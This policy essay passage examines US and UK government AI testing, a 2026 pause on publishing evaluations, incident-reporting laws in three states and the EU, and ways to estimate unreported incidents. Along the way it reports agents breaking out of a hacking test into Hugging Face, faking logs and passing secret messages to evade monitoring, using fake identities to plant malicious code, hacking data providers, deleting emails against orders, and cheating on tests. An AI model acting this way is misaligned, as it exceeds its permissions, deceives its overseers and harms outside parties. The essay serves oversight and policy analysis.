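Another reason is practical. Most of these Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and the centre doesn't need permission to test them. It tests unreleased American models under voluntary agreements with the developers. Such agreements don't rule out publication, though, since the 2024 evaluations were published under them.

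CAISI kept writing about model misbehaviour. In December 2025, six months after the renaming, it described on its research blog how models cheat on tests of autonomous work and how its staff used AI tools to find the cheating. In September 2025, OpenAI credited the centre with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which the company then fixed. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the centre was expected to turn from AI safety to accelerating AI, but it carried on testing.

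American findings can therefore reach the public through a developer, though this may have become less common. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The centre may have found nothing worth listing, since it has less than a third of the British institute's staff, or its findings may not have been published.

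### What Britain kept and what it dropped

The British institute (AISI) is a better test of whether a name change alone can silence people, because it kept its funding and ministers said its work would not change. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published ten months after the renaming, covered loss of control. In 2026 AISI wrote that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that the institute published technical guidance that October on gaps in how developers train and evaluate advanced models.

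The British institute lost bias as a subject because a minister, Peter Kyle, took it out of the institute's remit. A year earlier, in early 2024, the institute had published examples of racial stereotyping by image generators.

Misinformation is a less clear case. Kyle did not name it, and in December 2025 researchers at the institute published experiments in *Science*, with almost 77,000 participants, on how chatbots change people's political opinions. Methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, which is a finding about misinformation regardless of how it is labelled.

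Renaming alone did not stop government testers from publishing in Britain or in the United States, where the centre published for a year after it was renamed in 2025. But the British case is weak evidence of how testers behave when politicians start removing their directors, as happened in Washington.

### The pause of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security. A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

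On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the White House officials responsible for science and cyber policy, asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". His main example of the centre's value was its work on Chinese models, in which it had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek.

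Members of Congress asked more questions in August, according to ABC News. Neither Kratsios nor Cairncross appears to have explained the pause publicly. When the Associated Press asked about the centre in November, the White House did not answer its specific questions but pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

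The centre had resumed publishing evaluations months before the Associated Press stated in November that it "has stopped publishing its research". It finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July, about five weeks after the reported instruction (CAISI, 2026). The Kimi K3 assessment followed within a week, and NIST lists one of GLM-5.3 after that. The Associated Press's statement was therefore too broad. The centre has published no evaluation devoted to an American model since 2024, but that was already true before the pause.

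Counting publications would not have revealed the pause, because the evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were only 11 weeks apart and the gap before DeepSeek V4 Pro was longer. The public knows about the instruction because someone told a newspaper. It is unclear what the instruction held back. The centre might have had nothing ready to publish, or it might have had a report on an American model.

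### American models without their names

The newer evaluations still include American models for comparison. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, and the strongest American models completed 28.5. A second test used 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The strongest models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

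These figures about American models are alarming, but the two institutes mostly don't name the models. They also turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, so the results don't show how the public versions behave.

The centre may have left out the names to protect American companies, for security reasons, or simply to summarise several results conveniently. It named OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as comparisons in its assessment of GLM-5.2 six days earlier, so it had no general rule against naming American models. The British institute also compared GLM-5.2's hacking skills with those of Opus 4.6 and reached a similar result, which is some reassurance that politics had not distorted the American measurement.

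### "SI control incidents"

The centre's publications since the September order describe failures in the new vocabulary. The most relevant is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which the centre wrote in October with the National Security Agency and the government's main cybersecurity agency. It contains ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents.

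The three agencies define a "super intelligence control incident" as an agent breaking its operator's rules or controls without being instructed to. The rule doesn't have to be written down. If an attacker tricked the agent into the action, the agencies treat the action as instructed and don't count it.

They also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target, though one event can be both.

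The agencies list "exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error" among their examples, so the evaluator could record the model's escape as a control incident even if the sandbox was badly built. If the model had only come close to escaping, she could record a near miss, meaning a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

Other work also continued after the name change. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a meeting of more than 400 people held in May, four months before the order. The report covers harm from misuse, malfunction and "unintended actions". On 24 November, after the Associated Press story, the centre released a draft on measuring "uplift", which in AI testing usually means how much a model improves on what people can do without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites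 comments until 22 February 2027.

However, guidance, such as a definition of a control incident, is easier to publish than test results, because a report that a particular company's model had caused such an incident might embarrass someone.

### Why did officials pause the reports?

Secrecy is the explanation with the most evidence. The June order told the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and the cybersecurity agency to create a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring how well advanced models can hack. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers, as Budd notes in his letter. If the centre had kept publishing similar measurements, it might have revealed what the new process was meant to protect. The timing and the reason officials reportedly gave are both consistent with this explanation.

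The secrecy lasted through the summer. Gary Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested records about how the government decides which advanced models companies may release. The group also sued. The government sent 132 pages, but Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, thought they revealed very little.

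But classification doesn't explain the whole pattern. The order's benchmarks concern hacking, so they give no obvious reason to withhold a finding that a model deceived its testers. The centre also published Kimi K3's hacking results in detail. Officials may have wanted to hide only what the strongest American models could do, which would be a reasonable security precaution. It would also spare those models' makers some embarrassment, and an outsider couldn't tell which motive mattered more.

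Deference to industry is therefore plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) criticises the administration's "susceptibility to outside interests". Transformer reports that business leaders helped shape the decisions on Anthropic's models that summer, and that in May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. But OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, and nobody has shown that any company asked it to stop publishing.

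The losses of staff and directors probably reduced how much the centre could do, but they don't explain a sudden pause well. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was director for four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Yet the centre published its DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation soon after Burns left, and Transformer's two sources said testing continued during the pause.

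Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, so staff might also reasonably worry about seeming too close to the company or to its way of talking about risk. That is a guess, because no one at the centre has publicly described changing a finding for this reason.

Of the possible causes of the pause, vocabulary has the weakest evidence. The 2025 renaming came a year before the pause, and Trump signed the "Super Intelligence" order almost four months after it began. The reported instruction also applied to a type of document regardless of its wording, so an evaluator who replaced "loss of control" with "security finding" still could not have published her report.

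### Closer to the White House

White House officials were involved in running the centre before the pause. In April 2026 Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage it jointly, according to the account Reuters relayed in October. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason for moving three of the centre's senior officials closer to the president's staff. By November the centre had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was doing that job in addition to his own.

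The worry is that AI policymakers will now see the test results first and can ask for changes. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions.

The more hopeful interpretation is that testers who work next to the president's advisers might at least be heard. The centre had little influence before. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's Fable only days before the company had to take the model offline, but its results hardly affected the decision. No one in the federal government or at the AI companies had a legal duty to listen to the centre.

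The British institute's record suggests that a government AI tester can be close to political leaders and still publish. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute still publishes findings that AI companies would probably rather not see published. However, it has a much larger budget, and no one has reported that it was told to stop its public reports.

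Both interpretations could prove right, since the centre might gain influence over decisions while the public sees less of the evidence behind them. No one has yet produced an altered report, and the extra money has not arrived. The centre's regular budget is still $10 million a year, and a temporary loan adds about $5 million a year, according to Transformer. A House bill would double the regular budget to $20 million and write the centre's responsibilities into law. That would make it harder for a president to sideline the centre, but it would not require anyone to publish the centre's findings.

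### What could a tester do about a suppressed finding?

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 bars federal agencies from punishing most civil servants for revealing what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, gross mismanagement, an abuse of authority or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A 2012 amendment extended this protection to revealing censorship of research, which it defines as "any effort to distort, misrepresent, or suppress research, analysis, or technical information". If a manager made an evaluator change "loss of control" to "security finding", that might count as distortion.

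She would still have to reasonably believe that the censorship involved or would cause one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing or danger. Censorship of a report about a model that escaped once and hurt nobody might not qualify. The law therefore protects her best when she reports the most serious failures, which she would be most likely to report anyway.

She has even fewer options if a finding is classified. She could take it to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates retaliation against federal employees. Giving it to a journalist would not be protected and could be a crime. If the testing moved to the NSA, the 1989 act would not cover her colleagues there. Intelligence staff have separate protections for reporting through official channels, but none for going to the press.

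A tester might also doubt that whistleblower protections would work in time. Trump dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel in early 2025, and the board that hears whistleblowers' appeals spent several months of that year without enough members to decide cases. Even if she eventually won her case, she could spend a long time without a job, the kind of hardship Schauer thought would deter lawful speech.

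These laws protect employees who reveal that someone else suppressed a finding. If she had softened the report herself, choosing "containment fault" because she guessed what her superiors wanted, none of them would help her because she would have no one to accuse.

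## Do legal duties to report AI incidents survive a change of vocabulary?

AI developers' legal duties to report incidents do not change when official vocabulary does. The duties depend on what a model did and whom it harmed, and no legislature has made a phrase such as "AI safety" part of the test. The laws' narrow coverage is a bigger weakness. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no AI break-in has yet clearly met the reporting threshold in any of the three American states that have passed such laws.

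### What developers must report in three states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The same four appear in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the final text of the RAISE Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

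| Critical safety incident | Further condition | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | Death or bodily injury | Harm |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Harm results; the risk itself must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Harm |
| The developer loses control of the model | Death or bodily injury | Harm |
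| The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Event |

These tests apply regardless of what the developer calls an incident. If a model's escape injured someone, the developer would have to report a loss of control even if all its engineers had recorded it as a "containment fault".

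Officially renaming the technology from AI to SI matters just as little. California and New York define an "artificial intelligence model" by its function, inferring from its input how to generate outputs. All three states limit the duty to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning.

Changing the vocabulary does not change the number of operations used to train a model, but that number is a crude measure of danger. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that a model's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which people use it would be better guides. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

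| State | Who receives the report | Deadline | First annual summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering the incident | From January 2027 |
| New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it did | From January 2028 |
| Illinois | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred | By January 2029 |

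In every state the developer has only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York and Illinois set shorter reporting deadlines than California, but when the deadline period begins may matter more than its length. In California it begins when a developer discovers a "critical safety incident", so a company whose staff are still arguing about what to call an event could claim that it hasn't discovered one yet. That claim is weaker in Illinois, where the period begins once the company knows enough facts. New York's law mentions both starting points.

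Every developer of such a model must report incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined for failing to do so. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California, while in New York and Illinois it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The public learns little from these reports, because individual reports are exempt from public records laws in all three states and the annual summaries contain only anonymised totals. People can learn more from the documents that developers must publish when they release a model. Large developers must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments in them, and must describe the kind of material they redact and explain why.

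### Europe's harm test and its code of practice

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. This duty also depends on whether harm has occurred. It covers the deaths, damage and disruption mentioned earlier, as well as breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

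The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI adds deadlines. Companies may sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI has signed it. Signatories have two days to make a first report on a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

The five-day category comes closest to an event test, because a break-in can be serious even if no one can show lasting damage. The Commission also says serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance is not binding. A company could therefore have promised to report a break-in that the Act itself may not cover.

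### The Hugging Face breach under each law

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to be taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face. The incident shows how these definitions work in practice, assuming the models were large enough for SB 53 to apply.

The breach hurt nobody, so it doesn't meet the two triggers that require a death or injury. California counts a loss of control only if it causes bodily harm, though most people would call this breach a loss of control. The catastrophic risk trigger fits the conduct better, because SB 53 mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But nothing at Hugging Face approached that trigger's thresholds of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

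The deception category is harder to apply. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that METR's investigation found the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. SB 53 excludes deception in an "evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not lying to OpenAI. A company lawyer could reply that a hacking test invites the model to get around controls. The state would also have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

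California's officials did not think the law applied. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before METR published its findings about the faked logs, so the strongest argument that the deception trigger applied was not yet public. In September, a spokesperson for the office similarly told Mission Local that lawmakers had not meant SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

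That answer treats the breach as a cybersecurity problem, as OpenAI did at first. An official who started from the faked logs would have looked at the law's deception trigger instead. The state's conclusion may still be right, because the law sets a high threshold, but the choice of category affects which part of the law people read.

| Regime | Did OpenAI have to report the breach? |
|---|---|
| California | No, according to state officials |
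| New York and Illinois, if their laws had been in force | Probably not, since they use California's definition |
| EU AI Act | Unclear, because the breach caused little of the harm the Act lists |
| EU code of practice | Probably, within five days |

OpenAI notified the EU authorities. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Formal proceedings seem to have come later, if at all, since on 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission still planned to open them. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue a research exemption puts such tests outside the Act.

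Reporting deadlines would have made little difference, since OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly a day after linking its security alert to Hugging Face. A report on the warning signs in late May would have been more useful, but nobody had been harmed by then, so they were at most a near miss. In these states, a near miss is reportable only if it fits the narrow deception trigger.

The law also does not cover models that deceive someone other than their developer. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes tests in July 2026 in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access. The agents, built on Anthropic and OpenAI models, took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Some created fake identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. This was plainly deceptive, but it was aimed at an outsider,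 and SB 53 covers only deception "against the frontier developer".

### The federal route since October

The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous behaviour by an AI model. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, list several older laws that might apply. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it matters to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers about product safety. But a developer that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if the model exposed no data and cost investors nothing.

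In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". But the Force's members did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting that week.

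Instead they put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building a reporting system meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The Force also gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology.

The demand has no legal force of its own, but companies may feel they have to obey it. Michael works for the Pentagon, which had already classified Anthropic as a supply chain risk that year. Andrew Ferguson, another of the Force's leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission. A company that ignored the demand could reasonably worry about losing contracts or being investigated, even if no statute required it to report anything.

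The day after the meeting, NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published their voluntary practices. Their definition of an incident is the broadest of any American scheme, since a "super intelligence control incident" can occur inside a developer's own test and harm nobody. The Hugging Face breach would easily have qualified. Hoefer explains that the agencies also want developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system.

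So companies can ignore the scheme that covers the most incidents. It lets them report incidents and near misses to the three agencies, and Michael's system is also meant to warn the government. Neither gives the public a right to see what companies report.

A voluntary channel could still be useful. When an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company took a month to tell the Australian government and did so through an email address for general enquiries, Fischer and Presta report. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. An agreed contact and a short form would not have forced the company to report, but it would have had fewer excuses for the delay.

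### Where vocabulary can still matter

Politically sensitive words can still affect reporting under these laws, most likely inside the company, because the developer is the first to decide whether anything reportable happened. Members of the public can also submit reports in all three states, but outsiders rarely know about a failed test.

Reasonable descriptions of Anthropic's break-ins differ widely. The company eventually settled on "misaligned". Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames faulty test environments that older cybersecurity standards could have prevented. Lemieux and Abouzeid prefer "deviant", partly because they think "misalignment" keeps attention on the developer and hides the failures of the platforms and software registries involved. Someone who accepts Thallam's description would look for a broken sandbox and might never ask whether the model had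 deceived anyone.

SB 53 limits the use of euphemism. It prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer acted reasonably and in good faith. An engineer can still attribute a model's escape to a bad setting if they honestly believe that was the cause. But if a manager knows that the model concealed its actions and calls the incident a logging error to avoid state scrutiny, the company could be found to have violated the law.

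The report forms are fairly resistant to changes in wording. All three states require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Only the reasons have to use the legal categories, so an official who disagrees with the developer's category can still read in the plain statement that, for example, the model altered a log.

The federal system may depend more on categories. If Michael's staff build a menu from the problems officials have mentioned so far, it will include "breach", "hack" and "jailbreak". A report about a model that lied to its testers without breaking into anything might end up under "other". Anyone who later counted the reports by category would then find none for deception, even though nobody had forbidden the word.

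California's Office of Emergency Services may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules if the federal reporting standards are at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses this option no longer has to report separately to California. It could report to the federal government using federal terms, and the state might not receive a copy.

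The New York State Senate closed this gap by requiring developers to send the state a copy whenever they report to federal authorities instead. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if the substitute also requires independent audits. The October practices might not meet California's standard, especially if they have no comparable deadline. If California did designate them, though, they would become binding on any developer that chose to rely on them, because failing to follow them would violate state law.

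Two other provisions of SB 53 leave room for federal influence. Each year California's technology department must recommend whether to update the definition of a "frontier model", and its recommendation must match any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. If Congress adopted a narrow definition of "Super Intelligence", the state might come under pressure to follow it. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A clause requiring a developer to write "SI" would not create such a conflict, since a report can include both names, but a clause keeping test results secret might.

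California's attorney general and emergency office may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government after considering trade secrets and security, but they do not have to. In the annual summary, staff could describe an incident as "loss of control" or just count it in a broad total for "security events", and few readers could tell which they had done.

### Protection for employees who disagree

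SB 53 protects an employee who discloses that her company has misclassified an incident or failed to report it, if her job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. She can tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk.

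Large developers must also let these employees report problems anonymously inside the company. The company must tell the person each month what it is doing about the report, and share reports and responses with its directors and officers at least quarterly. The monthly update addresses the belief that speaking up is futile, which Morrison and Milliken identified as a cause of silence.

The California Legislature made it easier for such an employee to win in court. Once she shows that her disclosure contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. She can also ask for a temporary order before the case ends, and the judge must consider "the chilling effect on other covered employees" when deciding whether to grant it.

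Other staff have some protection under California's older whistleblower law, which covers all employees who report violations of any law, including SB 53, as the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that outside evaluators have no protection from retaliation under the act, so a company could end its relationship with a testing group that reported a finding to the state.

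Most of these protections are less useful when the law doesn't require a report. If the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold, OpenAI broke no reporting duty by keeping it from the state, so an employee who disclosed it could not cite a breach of that duty. She would need some other violation or reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe, which means more than 50 serious casualties or over a billion dollars in damage. SB 53 also doesn't list journalists as recipients, so the OpenAI employees who told Reuters about the German wiki could not have relied on the law's main protection.

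The Illinois General Assembly copied much of California's whistleblower section but left out the special rules on the burden of proof and temporary orders. The final New York law has no whistleblower section. An earlier version banned retaliation against employees who reported substantial risks, according to the National Law Review. Employees in New York still have the state's general whistleblower law, but they lose the rights designed for people who test AI models.

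### How could the laws catch more?

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends seven changes:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of the more serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an AI agent's actions to the right agent.
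5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Test "safe harbour" schemes, which limit the penalties for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out and share the lessons with other companies.

The first two changes would do the most to make wording matter less. At present a developer can avoid the duty to report by establishing that nobody was hurt or that the model was only taking a test. If neither fact removed the duty, the company would gain less from describing an escape as a minor testing problem. Better record-keeping would also help, because a later investigator could check the logs and disagree with the original label.

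An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a broader reporting trigger that covered the "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", the National Law Review reports. Under that wording, a developer might have had to report a broken sandbox even if it insisted that the model itself was sound. Thallam and a researcher who blames the model would then have filed the same report without first having to agree on the cause. The governor signed the narrower final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The new office can still add some reporting requirements by regulation.

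Audits are another check on a company's choice of words. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year starting in 2028, the law's second year in force, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the company's published documents and other relevant material. The audit covers whether the developer follows its safety framework, including its procedures for identifying incidents. It doesn't directly cover whether the developer filed every required report, but an auditor who reads the original records has a good chance of noticing a missing one.

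Safe harbours address a different problem. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome to file. Federal officials may be moving in the same direction. According to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a November news post by the software company Emergent, the Super Intelligence Force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents. The account relies on an unnamed official. The advice would not stop private lawsuits, but it would be a notable change from the threats of October.

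Mission Local reports that OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed the stricter SB 1047, have since called for a stronger SB 53. In Congress, one bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. This would be a federal event test that applied before anyone got hurt.

The main objection to broader reporting duties is that they would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. Anthropic's review last July covered 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins. If a near-miss rule had covered one run in a thousand, the company would have filed about 141 reports, most of them trivial, and a small state office could easily miss the important ones. Companies might also report everything to protect themselves and have lawyers make the language as vague as possible, much as they filled their securities filings with boilerplate about cyber risks.

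This is a good argument against requiring a full investigation of every odd test result, but a weak one for excluding near misses entirely. A legislature could require an immediate report when a model gets past a control and a simple monthly list of lesser events. NASA already sorts large numbers of aviation reports, but it has analysts who know aviation, and states would have to pay for analysts who know AI.

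Short deadlines can also push companies to explain an incident too early. Anthropic, for example, blamed its test setup in July and its models in September. All three states already let developers amend an initial report, so a company could send the logs and a plain account within 72 hours, then wait until its researchers have rerun the test to decide whether to call the model misaligned.

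## How could one tell whether AI incident reporting has been chilled?

If a developer reports 40 model failures one year and 20 the next, it may have built safer models, its staff may have stopped reporting half of the failures they see, or they may have started filing half of them under names that nobody counts. The published total alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

A fall in reports could well reflect a real fall in incidents. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Anthropic reran the same situations with several models after its break-ins, and that newer models acted harmfully in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Claude Mythos 5.

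Rising counts are also hard to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm in about 2.4 million conversations with Americans in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But total conversations on the subject rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with such responses fell from 60% to a third. These estimates are rough because they assume that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT. Over the same period, recorded cases of such harm in the AI Incident Database rose from two to at least 10,014, almost entirely because two new entries together summarised thousands of cases.

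### The dark figure

Criminologists call the crimes missing from official records the dark figure. Albert Biderman and Albert Reiss wrote a paper on it in 1967, when American researchers had begun asking random households whether anyone had been a victim of crime. These surveys found far more crime than the police had recorded. An anonymous survey of AI testers could similarly ask how many failures they had seen and how many they had reported. But it would miss failures in logs that nobody had read. Crime surveys have less of this problem because people usually know when they have been robbed.

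Lemieux and Abouzeid apply the term "dark figure" to AI incidents and consider it a structural feature of the record, because the company that runs an agent also controls the logs, the labels and the timing of any announcement. Their examples mostly concern detection. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of the cases it disclosed, and the company has said that reviewing its agents' logs will take months.

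Those gaps would exist even if nobody were afraid to report failures. If monitors check a random fifth of samples and catch five failures, about 25 probably occurred. Doubling the coverage would roughly double the count, even if people were no more willing to report. A trend in reported failures therefore means little unless the company also publishes how much it monitored.

### What outsiders found

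Outsiders can sometimes find incidents without access to a company's logs. Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, searched the public records of urlquery.net, a security service that scans web addresses. Agents had been using the service to get around limits on their internet access. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) released tens of thousands of queries that apparently came from such agents.

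The earliest strong evidence dates from 6 March 2026, when an agent was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. It requested the data directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally packed a small program into a web address. This was about two months before the earliest incident already linked to OpenAI's agents. Weaker evidence from November 2025 would predate every incident that any company has disclosed, including Anthropic's break-in from January.

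In May and June agents also tried to hack three providers of public data while working on ordinary research tasks. Cable and colleagues linked two of these attempts to the agents that had taken over the German wiki. None seems to have succeeded, although the public records are incomplete.

A week later, the team reported more cases in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), after re-examining the same data and adding a Portuguese web archive. These included failed attempts against the US Department of Education and Canada's national archives. Transluce's running list, *Incident Investigations*, also includes a volunteer's report of models from other developers, including MiniMax and Grok, trying to get past bot checks during benchmark runs.

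The data prove that the public record was incomplete, but not that anyone had kept quiet. OpenAI may not have known about the activity in March, or it may have known and told only a regulator. To tell which, an investigator would need to see when the company's staff first noticed the activity.

A second outside source is people who post about their own AI tools. *Scheming in the wild* drew on about 3.4 million X posts that mentioned AI alongside words for deception or shock and included an image or a link to a chat. A language model discarded most of them, and another scored the rest from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour. Merging duplicates left 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. In one, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. The evidence for most incidents was not overwhelming, since 516 of them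 scored 5, the lowest score that counted.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3. A greater willingness to complain about AI therefore explains only part of the increase. People may have been using more agents or become better at documenting what went wrong.

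The researchers think the true rate is almost certainly higher. Many users never post, professional developers may have to keep their work confidential, and less technical users may not recognise what they have seen. The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the 698 incidents. The researchers believe that only AI developers' internal monitoring data could show how many are missing.

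Posts like these could still help detect a chilling effect, because most people complaining about a coding assistant have no federal contract to lose. If their reports kept rising while a developer's own reports fell, safer models would be a less convincing explanation for the developer's decline in reports. The comparison is imperfect because users see released products, while the most serious incidents of 2026 happened in companies' internal tests.

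### Estimating what nobody listed

Comparing two incomplete lists of incidents can give a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. A biologist nets some fish, marks them and puts them back. If 40% of the fish in her next catch are marked, she infers that the first catch was about 40% of the fish in the lake.

The same reasoning works for a company's list of incidents and a list compiled by outsiders:

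1. The company lists 40 incidents, outsiders list 30, and 12 appear on both lists.
2. The company therefore listed 12 of the outsiders' 30, or 40%.
3. If it also listed 40% of all incidents, the total is 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100.

The general formula for the estimated total is *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of incidents on both. Here *N* is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. The two lists contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 appear on neither. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses patterns of overlap between reporting systems to estimate the number of deaths that none of them recorded.

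The method becomes more useful when someone repeats it. The numbers below are invented.

| What happened | Company lists | Outsiders list | On both | Estimated total | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 | 40% |
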